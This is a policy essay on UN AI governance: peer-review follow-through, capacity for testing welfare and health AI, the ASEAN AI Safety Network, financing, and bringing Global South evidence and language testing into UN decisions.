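The recommendations are not binding, and the Council has just one rule for states that refuse to take part. After "exhausting all efforts" to encourage a state to cooperate, it "will address, as appropriate, cases of persistent non-cooperation". UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) notes that this wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

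For years this hardly mattered, because almost every state took part. All 193 members participated in the first cycle. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but appeared nine months later. Nicaragua was questioned in 2024 and received 279 recommendations, but then left the process without answering them, according to Lane and Storey's *Achieving Universality* (2026).

The United States went further, announcing in August 2025 that it would not take part in its UN human rights review. It submitted no report and missed the session that November. The Council rescheduled the session for 10 November 2026, and the United States missed that too. "We give no credibility to the agency," a State Department spokesperson said, according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN* (2026). No other country has missed its review twice in the procedure's nearly 20 years, according to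 Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reported that the Council postponed the review until January 2027.

The Council says it can't hold a review without the state concerned. If the Dialogue copied that rule, the United States, which already objects to the Dialogue, could block its own review by staying away. UPR Info opposes reviewing a state in its absence, arguing that a dialogue needs two sides. It suggests that absent states should lose the right to question others, and that NGOs and UN agencies should be able to keep submitting evidence. Losing that right would matter little to a government that doesn't want to attend. Continuing to publish the evidence seems more useful, because journalists, courts and opposition parties in that country can use it whether or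 not a delegation attends.

### What a review of welfare software might look like

Belmara, an invented middle-income country, pays a monthly child allowance to two million families. Its welfare ministry uses software from a foreign company to score claims for fraud. A high score stops the payment until the family proves its claim is valid. Last year the ministry suspended payments to 60,000 families, of whom 9,000 appealed and 5,400 won.

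The government's 20 pages would describe the data protection law, the money saved and a policy that "humans remain in control". The UN compilation might include a passage from UNICEF about children in families that lost the allowance. In the stakeholder summary, legal aid groups would report that 60% of appeals succeed and that families in a minority-language region lose payments three times as often as others.

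The ministry and the lawyers could both be honest, since the ministry counts every suspension as a saving and the lawyers see only the families who came for help. The appeals show that at least 9% of the suspensions were wrong, but they are not evidence about the 51,000 families who never appealed. Some of those families were presumably committing fraud, and others may not have understood the letter.

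A well-prepared reviewer would therefore ask whether an official reads the file before the payment stops, and whether the ministry has ever checked a random sample of suspensions. A third useful question is whether its contract allows it to test the software. The recommendations might run from easy to hard:

- Continue efforts to use AI responsibly.
- Take further steps to reduce wrongful suspensions.
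- By December 2028, require an official to review every file before a payment stops, and publish the error rate in a yearly random sample of 1,000 suspensions, broken down by region and language.

Judging by past practice, Belmara would support the first two and might well note the third, perhaps because it has no auditors. An offer of help could change that. UPR Info would like an online form where recommending states can tick a box if they are ready to provide money or expertise. If another country offered to train and pay two auditors for three years, Belmara might agree to the random sample, though not to the review of every file.

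If 30% of the suspensions in the first sample turned out to be wrong, and 12% in the next year's, outsiders could see that something had improved, even if they argued about why. Without the sample, the ministry could publish an ethics charter, appoint a "responsible AI officer" and truthfully report progress on the two vague recommendations. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, argues that states under UN monitoring adopt some visible measures to signal that they intend to comply. A charter is among the most visible of these measures and the easiest to adopt.

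The example also shows where the human rights model fits AI badly. Four and a half years between reviews is too long, because by then the ministry might have replaced the software. A short yearly update on two or three numbers would be more useful than a long report twice a decade. The review also covers only states, so the company that built the software would not have to answer to anyone, even though it may be the only party that knows how the software works.

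### Who could set this up?

The Dialogue is too short for a full copy of the Universal Periodic Review, which spends three and a half hours on each country. Two days of UN meetings come to roughly 12 hours, enough to review three countries a year, so reviewing all 193 would take about 64 years. The Human Rights Council reviewed 48 countries a year by setting aside six weeks for the work.

Smaller versions of the follow-through could be built, and much of what the essay asks for needs no new mandate. The table separates what the Co-Chairs could do now, what would need a new General Assembly decision, and what a group of governments could start without outside approval.

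| | Co-Chairs, under the current resolution | General Assembly, by a new decision | Willing states alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workstreams | Choose a few topics and propose them in the summary as continuing work | Create permanent groups with staff and a budget | Fund a group and invite others to join |
| Stewards | Ask for volunteers and print their names | Give them duties that last from one Dialogue to the next | Volunteer, and publish a work plan |
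| Reporting | Give stewards time on the programme | Ask every government to report on a fixed schedule | Answer the same questions and review each other |
| Evidence | Publish a summary of submissions and a reply | Give outsiders a right to submit evidence and receive an answer | Commission studies and respond to them |

The options in the first column need few resources, but the next pair of Co-Chairs can drop a workstream without explaining why. Outgoing and incoming Co-Chairs could guard against this by agreeing on the list together, which the resolution does not prevent. The Scientific Panel could help with evidence. The UN General Assembly lets it add thematic briefs to its yearly report "as it deems necessary", and it may also give updates and hear views up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). A steward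 could suggest a subject for a brief, but the Panel would be free to decline.

Governments came close to scheduling a new Assembly decision in 2025. The third draft of the resolution before the UN General Assembly (2025) would have started talks on a separate "Resolution on AI governance", to be adopted before the review of the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators removed this from the next draft, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), and the final text asks only for "common understandings". Some governments evidently did not want to commit in advance to another resolution, though the Assembly can still adopt one at any time.

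The coming review of the Compact is the natural occasion to adopt the follow-through the essay asks for. Money may be a bigger obstacle than votes. The Assembly needs a simple majority for most decisions and two-thirds for budgetary ones, and it approved the list of Scientific Panel members by far more than either. But the UN is short of money, and the United States is the largest contributor to its regular budget. A proposal for permanent workstreams with their own staff would have to compete for money with programmes the UN is already cutting. A proposal that adds duties for stewards and a fixed reporting date, but few staff, has a much better chance.

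Willing states could move fastest. Ten governments from different regions could agree on a page of questions about AI in welfare, answer them, and question each other at a side event in New York in May 2027. The human rights data provides some support for this. In UPR Info's study, governments acted on 66% of the pledges they had volunteered, compared with 55% of the recommendations they had accepted from others. But pledges made up only about 1% of the sample, and people tend to volunteer for things they already plan to do. A voluntary group would also miss the countries that most need questioning. The founding members would matter a lot, since whoever writes the first questions usually decides what later members have to report.

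The UN has some experience with working groups that lack formal power. In 2005, governments agreed to create the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting with no oversight role and no binding output. It first met in 2006, and volunteers soon set up "dynamic coalitions", which work all year on subjects such as access for people with disabilities. "Best practice forums", which write reports and guidance, came later. So a weak mandate doesn't prevent workstreams, and the Dialogue could probably have them within a year if enough people volunteered.

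The Forum has had more trouble getting anyone to use the results. By 2012, a UN working group on improving the Forum was asking for more tangible outputs. Participants can write an excellent report on internet access, but no ministry has to read it or reply. If the Dialogue's Co-Chairs can add only one thing to the Forum's model, it should probably be a promised reply. Before a workstream starts, at least one government or UN agency should promise to answer the workstream's report in public at the next session and say which proposals it will take up.

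## Why does the essay treat trained officials and testing tools as the foundation of governance?

In the invented example of Belmara, the welfare ministry might have refused to check a random sample of its suspended payments because it had no auditors. Bąk and colleagues think the same shortage would make AI rules ineffective almost anywhere. A parliament can ban discriminatory software, but the ban has little effect unless someone can identify which software discriminates. So they want governments to pay for trained people and testing tools first. They also ask for "institutionalized routines", which presumably means that the work should continue after a trained official changes jobs.

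### What three officials are missing

The essay briefly gives three examples: a regulator who can't evaluate a frontier model, a procurement office that can't assess bias, and a judge who can't rule on an automated decision. It doesn't say what each one lacks, though their needs are quite different.

| | Skill | Access | Equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Designing tests for dangerous abilities and interpreting the results | A version of the model without its safeguards, and the developer's own test results | Secure computers and a budget for running many tests |
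| Procurement office | Basic statistics and contract drafting | Decisions broken down by group, and a right to test the product before and after purchase | A set of past cases with known correct answers |
| Judge | Enough understanding to question an expert witness | The data, score and software version behind the decision | An independent expert, and a stored copy of the software |

The regulator has the hardest job because it must find out how much a model could help with a cyberattack if someone got around its safeguards. Anyone with a paid account can see the model refuse, but testing what it could do requires a version that doesn't refuse. For most leading models, only the developer can supply one.

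A procurement office needs much less. Suppose a fraud detector flags 30% of claims from a minority-language region and 10% of claims from elsewhere. This doesn't prove bias, because fraud might be more common in that region. The office would have to investigate a random sample of claims from both places, including ones the software did not flag, and compare how often the software flags honest families. If it flags 12% of them in the minority-language region and 4% elsewhere, the office has a strong case against the supplier. One person with a spreadsheet could do the calculation, provided the contract lets the office see the scores.

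The judge's problem is mostly legal. Judges hear poisoning cases without being chemists, and they could hear software cases the same way if they had an independent expert and the power to order disclosure. But even a well-trained judge can't reconstruct what happened if the supplier has updated the software since the decision and kept no copy, so a rule on keeping records would help more than training.

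"Capacity" covers some things that a course can provide and others, such as access, that only a law or a contract can. The essay's lists are almost entirely people and tools, and access gets much less attention than it deserves.

### Why a gap in one country might matter to others

The essay's argument that weak capacity is a problem for everyone depends on companies selling the same product in many countries. If twenty welfare ministries use one fraud detector and none of them can test it, a fault that a single competent office could have caught stays in all twenty. The argument works well for detecting faults but less well for providing remedies, because a court that can't rule on a benefit claim mainly fails the people in its jurisdiction.

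The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the essay draws. If a fault affects every customer, only some customers need to test well and publish the results to catch it. A few strong, shared testing centres could do that, so the argument doesn't show that every country needs its own. The exceptions are systems built for one country and products that fail only in a particular language, since foreign testers have little reason to look for those faults.

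Bąk and colleagues also argue that sovereignty depends on governments having their own experts. Without them, governments can't negotiate confidently with the companies that supply frontier models, and foreign consultants or corporations may effectively write their laws. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, similarly said in November that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how countries govern it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026).

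Expertise would help a government know what to ask for, such as testing rights or advance notice of updates. But bargaining power also depends on what the seller would lose by walking away, and a large company would lose little by refusing a small country's terms. The company would find it harder to refuse several countries that insisted on the same contract clauses. A well-informed government may also notice that a cheaper or open model would meet its needs, and having that alternative is probably the best bargaining position a small state can get.

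### How much capacity does Southeast Asia have?

The Brookings study by Chua and colleagues is the obvious place to check these claims, although it comes from the essay authors' own organisation and one of them, Sarin, contributed to it. AI Safety Asia held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 30 panellists from government, business, universities and civil society, representing all eleven countries in the region. The researchers added published material up to June 2025. They describe the country profiles as a selection of important points, not a full survey. People who agree to speak at an AI safety roundtable probably already think the subject needs more resources, so the study's facts about institutions are better evidence than the panellists' recommendations.

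The study sorts the countries into two groups. Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had national AI strategies and had adopted, or nearly adopted, broad voluntary rules. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no published strategy. Singapore had by far the most AI policy documents since 2020, at least 45, compared with 23 for the Philippines and between 12 and 18 for each of the other four in its group. These counts include ASEAN-wide documents and policies unrelated to safety. They also measure how much a government has written, which is a weak guide to what its officials can do.

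Several of the country findings support the essay on this point:

- **Brunei** formed a working group of 25 people, who drafted an AI ethics guide within three months, partly by borrowing from ASEAN's. If a latecomer can write principles that quickly, the text is not what the region is short of.
- **Indonesia** has had a national AI strategy since 2020 and a data protection law since 2022. In June 2024 a cyberattack still affected 282 government agencies, which had recovered only 2% of the breached data by the time of the study. A 2019 programme to standardise government data had produced modest results, and an auditor can't compare regions whose records don't match.
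- **Cambodia** had no rules specific to AI. Its panellists described the country as a consumer of the technology and wanted practical programmes, such as public education and job retraining, more than another high-level strategy.

Laos is a harder case for the essay. Panellists there wanted the government to start with basic digital literacy and infrastructure, then work on data sets and local talent. They agreed that capacity comes first, but they meant basic computer skills and working internet connections, and AI auditors would come much later.

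Training wouldn't fix some of the region's problems. Chua and colleagues report overlapping responsibilities among agencies in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and policies in Thailand that may not survive a change of government. Malaysia opened a National AI Office in December 2024, but analysts were unsure whether it would regulate anyone or only coordinate other agencies, and an office without legal powers can't make anyone act on its evaluators' findings, however skilled they are.

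The region has little capacity to evaluate advanced models. Singapore was the only country with an internationally recognised research centre for AI governance, while Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam had taken at least the first steps towards government-backed safety research. Even Singapore doesn't seem to want to do this work alone. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards at the UN in September 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

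The study's regional overview attributes the shortage of experts to tight budgets, low wages and a lack of training routes, but quantifies none of them. Readers can't tell from it whether the Philippines needs ten more evaluators or a thousand. Anyone seeking donor funding would need that figure, and a survey of regulators and audit offices could provide it fairly cheaply.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

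A shared institution is a sensible response to a shortage of experts, and the ASEAN AI Safety Network could become one. Digital ministers backed the idea in January 2025, and Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*. ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, had called it the first AI safety network endorsed by a whole region.

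The network is voluntary and non-binding, and the leaders left ministers to work out its funding later (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). It was to have a dedicated secretariat and a governing council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. In January 2026, the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026).

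By early December 2026 it was hard to find any public account of the network's budget, staff or completed work. New institutions often spend their first year hiring staff and finding offices, so this isn't proof of failure. The network already meets the essay's requirements for a workstream, including a subject, a responsible government and regional backing. Whether it can test products will depend on money and companies' cooperation, and the declaration guarantees neither.

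Its voluntary status would not prevent useful work. A small team in Kuala Lumpur could test software that several members already use, then send those members the results. The team could also draft a standard contract clause on testing rights, which any member could adopt without waiting for the others.

### Who would pay?

The largest proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which the UN's High-Level Advisory Body recommended in 2024. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI capacity-building with voluntary contributions. In response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion.

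The Secretary-General's staff divide countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable internet and power, few experts and usually no AI strategy. Tier 4 countries build leading models. The fund would spend two to four years moving a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or government bodies have basic computing and ministries are testing their first applications. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

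These sums are smaller than they sound. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year for four years. That would have to cover computing, data, models and skills as well as a national strategy. The UN plans to concentrate on fewer countries, which makes the money more useful but means the others have to wait.

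The fund would also pay for a somewhat different foundation from the one in the essay. The United Nations includes legislators, regulators and officials among the people who would gain knowledge at the first stage. But most of the components are things a country needs to use and develop AI, and legal frameworks for accountability and effective remedies appear only on the path to tier 3, by which point a country already uses AI widely in public services. Bąk and colleagues would want the judges and auditors in place well before that.

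The proposed sources of money are inventive but unproven. In one, large technology platforms would voluntarily contribute between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. The Secretary-General's staff point to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments imposed that charge rather than relying on voluntary contributions.

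At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He said that the UN General Assembly had encouraged the idea and that the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone as completed, but that milestone only required submitting the financing report. The fund still appears to be a proposal. Its main advocate, Guterres, leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

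Other promises of AI funding are larger. An African summit in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The United Nations warned that several recent announcements of this kind did not clearly identify their funding sources. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from the announced schemes. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). Such funding may greatly help a clinic that gets a new diagnostic tool, but the health ministry will still need someone who can check the tool.

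In Geneva the UN launched the UN AI Resource Hub, a much cheaper measure meant to be a single entry point to the help that UN bodies offer. Richardson (2026) reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that the UN had counted 508 AI tools in use across its agencies, and that many were hard to find and some duplicated each other. A good directory would save time, but a ministry with no specialists will still struggle to choose among 508 tools. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), participants also called for more investment in skills and institutions.

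Some training already exists. The German Agency for International Cooperation teaches officials a five-module course on topics such as public procurement and how to assess an algorithm's impact. The United Nations reports that over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This is an odd measure because countries, rather than individual graduates, adopt strategies, and many of those countries may have been writing one already. It would be more useful to know whether graduates later rejected a bad product or changed a contract. The ITU's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners, offers courses in AI literacy for the general public, so it does little to help a judge decide a case.

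### Objections

Training officials to test frontier models is largely wasted if companies don't let them examine the models, and the essay offers no way to compel access. But a legal right of access is equally useless if nobody in the office knows how to run a test, so governments need both. Officials can practise on models that developers publish for download. Most systems that decide on benefits or loans are much simpler than frontier models, so a buyer can often get access by making it a condition of the sale.

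Dependence on suppliers is a more serious problem, because the people with the most expertise and spare computing power often work for the companies that officials are supposed to check. The United Nations suggests that companies could offer computing credits and training cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". That exchange ought to worry a regulator, because an official who has learned about AI from one supplier may know that supplier's products well without ever hearing about their faults, and may know little about competing products.

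According to Richardson, Katy Strickland, the American representative in Geneva, argued that countries should bring industry into setting standards because companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments. Companies do know things that outsiders can't easily learn, and governments should use that knowledge. But these companies are often selling the products they know best, and buyers of medicines and aircraft don't usually rely on the seller's word alone. A ministry could accept the computing credits and technical briefings, ask a local university to write the course, and publish who paid for what. The same rule should apply to foreign aid agencies and organisations like AI Safety Asia, which have their own views about what officials ought to learn.

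The last objection is that poor countries have better uses for the money. In Highland Papua, an Indonesian province, the electrification rate was about 14% when Chua and colleagues wrote, compared with 100% in Jakarta. The United Nations replies that it would be short-sighted to cut spending on AI now, because the technology will shape economies for decades and neglected regions can become new markets. This is a reason to spread AI, but it has little bearing on whether to train judges and auditors.

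A better reply is that the cost of a system includes the cost of checking it. A ministry can afford a fraud detector only if it can also afford to test it, and a government that runs few automated systems needs few people to check them. By that standard, Highland Papua could spend its money on power lines for now, while the Indonesian city of Surabaya, which already uses AI to control its traffic lights, should be paying someone to check how well the AI works.

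## What would it take for the knowledge of less powerful countries to shape decisions?

Bąk and colleagues argue that people who live with AI systems know about faults that testers don't think to look for, and that the UN should treat this knowledge as evidence. Officials often draft the options before asking for comments. Comments at that stage may change which option is chosen, but they rarely add a new one.

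Suppose the welfare ministry in Belmara, the invented country with the fraud detector, drafts two options for handling a suspicious payment: stop it immediately, or send a letter and wait 30 days. Legal aid groups would presumably prefer the 30 days. If officials had talked to families before drafting the options, they might have learned that many couldn't read the ministry's letters, which arrive only in the national language. They could then have considered translating the letter, which might have helped more families than the 30-day wait.

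The essay argues that commercial incentives and national security concerns from a few places frame too much of the global debate. It lists harms that this narrow focus can hide: weaker institutions and community bonds, cultural and linguistic exclusion, exploitative labour, gendered abuse, and the loss of public trust and reliable information. Some of these are much easier to study than others. Helplines can count reports of fake sexual images, for example, but it's far from obvious how to measure AI's effect on community bonds.

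They want risk taxonomies, the lists of categories used to sort the ways AI can go wrong, to include harms that affected communities identify. The people who run incident databases can only count what they have a category for. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, suggest exploring local categories such as electoral manipulation and land rights. If land registry software gives a family's field to someone else and there is no category for land rights, a clerk might file the case under "data error", and nobody would notice when other families lost their fields the same way.

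The essay also calls for commissioning regional research and tests in local languages, and citing the results alongside the work of the big AI developers. Finally, it calls for reviewers to check whether any of this changed the Dialogue's conclusions.

### What an English-language test can miss

In Malawi, the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "I have thrown away water", Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). An advice service that relies on the literal meaning could miss the emergency and fail to tell the woman to get to a health facility.

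A tester could easily overlook the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose midwives collect 500 messages, of which 50 describe emergencies. In English, the service recognises 47 of the emergencies and handles 440 of the other 450 messages correctly, for an overall score of 97%. In the local language, it handles the ordinary messages equally well but recognises only 31 emergencies. Missed emergencies rise from 3 to 19, while the overall score falls by only three points, to 94%.

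Translating the English test into the local language might not reveal this. A translation program could produce a textbook phrase for broken waters that the service recognises, when the women who use the service would write something else. In a submission to the Dialogue, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Cornell Global AI Initiative warned that tests designed for English create blind spots and that machine-translated data can introduce errors, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity*. So testers need real messages from users, and someone who knows what they mean.

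Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the same New Delhi session that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently, so even a tool in standard Swahili may not suit either city. Masakhane was building data sets for 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages, or about 2.5%, though those languages probably account for a much larger share of speakers.

These examples show how a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a summary of a Geneva meeting on 8 July, describes models as "significantly easier to jailbreak" in languages with little training data. Jailbreaking a model means getting around its safeguards. The summary gives no figures and doesn't list the languages. Hickok and colleagues report that the UN's Scientific Panel also considers poor language coverage a safety risk. The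 claim is plausible because developers have much less good data in these languages. But a regulator choosing between two products would need to know how much less safe each one is in these languages.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which its founders launched at the New Delhi session, could supply some of these figures. Its founding partners include Digital Futures Lab, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the following year:

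- building benchmarks, meaning standard tests, for AI in several languages
- writing a taxonomy of gender-related harms for a database of incidents
- helping governments use test results when they buy AI
- developing better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- finding out whether AI health tools deliver what clinicians need

In July the network presented the outline of a Global South AI Safety Report, and it expects to release the first full edition by the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Its early findings were mostly about institutions. Weak institutions make failures harder to detect, and researchers in the Global Majority depend on others for computing power and safety expertise. These points are reasonable, but they could have been made without a new network. The benchmarks will be a better test of what the network can add.

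Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, regards benchmarks as a form of power because whoever designs one decides which risks to measure and what counts as safe performance. In the Malawi example, a designer who chose to measure overall accuracy would have approved the service, while one who chose to measure missed emergencies would probably have rejected it, although both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

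### Regional audit units

In its own submission to the Dialogue, the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit policy organisation, proposed a way to organise this work. According to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*, the institute wants regional units to audit AI systems, with support for benchmarks in many languages. It also wants developers to disclose the conditions and limits of their tests, including failure rates by language and gender.

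A regional unit makes sense for this work because many languages cross borders. Disclosing failure rates by language would also help buyers, but it isn't quite enough. In the invented Malawi test, the supplier could truthfully publish failure rates of 3% in English and 6% in the local language, and most buyers would accept them. The disclosure form would also have to cover the worst kind of error for each use, such as missed emergencies for a health service or wrongly stopped payments for a welfare office.

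The Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) calls for institutions and civil society groups from developing countries to lead similar testing before governments deploy AI in areas such as welfare, health and policing. The *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* from the Global Center on AI Governance, a founding partner of the research network, also proposes procedures for withdrawing a tool that doesn't deliver its intended benefits. Such procedures are useful because a system that passes testing may fail months later as language and software change.

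Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in New Delhi that careful evaluation takes a lot of work with local communities, and that Microsoft would want it done repeatedly for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings. No regional unit could cover all of that, so it would have to choose. A sensible rule would be to start with products that many people already use for decisions about their health, income or freedom. Ten languages and two kinds of product would be plenty for the first year.

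Buyers can insist on disclosure even though the Dialogue can't make it mandatory. Amir Banifatemi, whose job at the technology company Cognizant is similar to Crampton's, told the New Delhi session that companies face no penalty for being unsafe and so won't focus enough on safety. Losing a government contract would be a penalty, so the network's procurement project may have more effect than its benchmarks, though it can't achieve much without them.

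### What regional bodies have already written down

Governments outside the usual centres of power have also produced a lot of AI policy. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge study, examined 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC (a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They used a large language model to identify themes, checked the quotations by hand and mapped how the themes were connected.

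All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education and skills, work, gender equality and climate policy. So governments have already recognised at least two subjects on the essay's list, labour and gender, although a document about "AI and work" may cover training programmers without mentioning exploitation. The four bodies paid less attention to risks. The African Union's documents mentioned AI risks 19 times and digital transformation 66 times, and risks were not among the 15 most common themes for APEC or ASEAN.

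The four bodies favour different methods for reducing bias. APEC recommends supervised trials, and ASEAN wants safeguards when an organisation puts a system into use. The African Union aims to close the underlying gaps between men and women and between cities and villages, and the G20 asks for more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call these methods "functionally equivalent", because they believe different tools can achieve the same outcome.

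The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers studied what governments wrote, and a ministry could follow all four documents and still buy a biased fraud detector. Their sample is also an imperfect guide to the Global Majority, because APEC and the G20 both include the United States and Japan, and the G20 also includes several European countries.

The study is more useful as a guide to what a UN drafter should read before writing. For example, Turobov and colleagues point to ASEAN's policies for its 117 million informal workers, who have no formal employer. A drafter who starts from European or American law might require employers to tell workers when software assigns their tasks, which would do nothing for most of these people. Drafters can base options on this kind of knowledge, which is already public.

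### Tracing a request through the UN

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions for the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, but this figure doesn't show whether the suggestions made any difference. PNAI (2026), an Internet Governance Forum group, set a much higher standard in its submission, asking that stakeholders from developing countries be able to shape priorities and decisions. Participants at the 8 July meeting complained that multilateral processes had not shown how input shapes outcomes.

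Anyone can trace a request from one document to the next. For example, the Global South Alliance, a network of civil society groups, made a call for "red lines" (uses of AI that governments should ban outright) a priority in its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It later repeated the call with four other coalitions in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which came out while the Co-Chairs were preparing their summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the areas of convergence that the Co-Chairs identified.

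| Date in 2026 | Document | Wording on red lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 April | Global South Alliance submission | Agreed definitions would be a "critical outcome" |
| 31 July | Read-out by five coalitions | The summary "must call for clear prohibitions or moratoria", with examples such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring |
| 8 September | The Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence | None |

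The request became more specific between April and July but was missing from the headline findings. The Co-Chairs may not have ignored it, because they were listing points of agreement and a few determined governments could have prevented agreement on bans. But an 18-page summary also has room to record a minority view. A group that spent months on the proposal should be able to find out what happened to it, but the resolution doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

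Apparent successes need to be interpreted just as carefully. The four areas of convergence mention "linguistic" implications, and several groups had written to the UN about language. But the word is one of six adjectives that the General Assembly had already listed in resolution 79/325, so it can't be credited to the submissions. The Co-Chairs also said that countries need capacity and not just access to AI, as the Alliance had argued, but developing countries' governments had been saying much the same since the negotiations in 2025.

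The emphasis on protecting children is more interesting because children don't appear in the resolution's seven themes. Somebody's input probably made a difference, though it's unclear from the list whose. A match is generally better evidence of influence when the request was unusual and absent from the earlier text.

A fair review would need both the draft from before the consultation and the final text. Reviewers could draw 100 submissions at random from the roughly 1,500, pick the most specific request in each, and record whether the drafters adopted it, adopted part of it, rejected it with a reason or didn't answer. They could then compare the results for companies, governments and community groups. If drafters adopted 30% of companies' new requests and 5% of community groups', they would need to explain the gap, though it wouldn't prove bias because the requests might differ in quality.

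The consultations for the May 2027 session are the next opportunity. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new Co-Chairs still have to settle the roadmap, the themes and how to run the consultations. The Scientific Panel has begun to publish short thematic briefs, so a reviewer could count how often its members cite research from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Citations are a crude measure, because an author can cite a study without using it, but they are easy to count and would directly test one of the essay's demands.

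### Who speaks for whom?

The phrase "Global Majority" can suggest a unity that doesn't exist. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that the Group of 77 and China's statement in Geneva didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, a member of the group, explicitly tied AI to international human rights law. Leaving out human rights doesn't necessarily mean opposing them, since Japan didn't mention them either. The disagreement over data is clearer. In the Cambridge study, the African Union and ASEAN emphasised local control, while APEC and the G20 wanted data to move across borders.

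The essay's proposals can accommodate differences among less powerful countries. A taxonomy can include a harm that matters in Kenya and hardly exists in Vietnam, and a summary can set out two positions on data and name who holds each. These differences are a more serious problem for the proposed "regionally balanced" groups, because a committee may treat its one African member as speaking for 54 countries.

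Governments are also unreliable sources on the harms they cause. A ministry that uses AI to watch protesters is unlikely to propose including this in a taxonomy of harms. Aneja and Gupta point out that hierarchies of power exist within countries as well as between them, and they want a formal way for communities to submit evidence, with regional hubs that have their own mandate and resources. That would help, but governments will still negotiate the final text, so community groups will need at least one sympathetic delegation or a scientist on the Panel who takes up their findings.

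NGOs have a similar weakness, because nobody elected them. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, but these numbers don't measure how many people agree with them. NGOs sometimes disagree with their governments, and the public might agree with either side. Aneja and Gupta, for example, criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable, whereas the legal commentary identifies universal access as a recurring theme in Geneva and the one most likely to produce commitments.

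How much a speaker's mandate matters depends on the claim. If a midwife reports that a health service misunderstands a common phrase, anyone can check, so it doesn't matter whether she holds office. An NGO that says Africans want a ban on facial recognition is claiming to speak for them, so it should provide a survey or other evidence. Organisers of a proposed "Citizens' Track" hope to support hundreds of community assemblies on AI and connect them to the next Dialogue. These could be better evidence of what people want, as long as the organisers don't just invite people who already care about AI.

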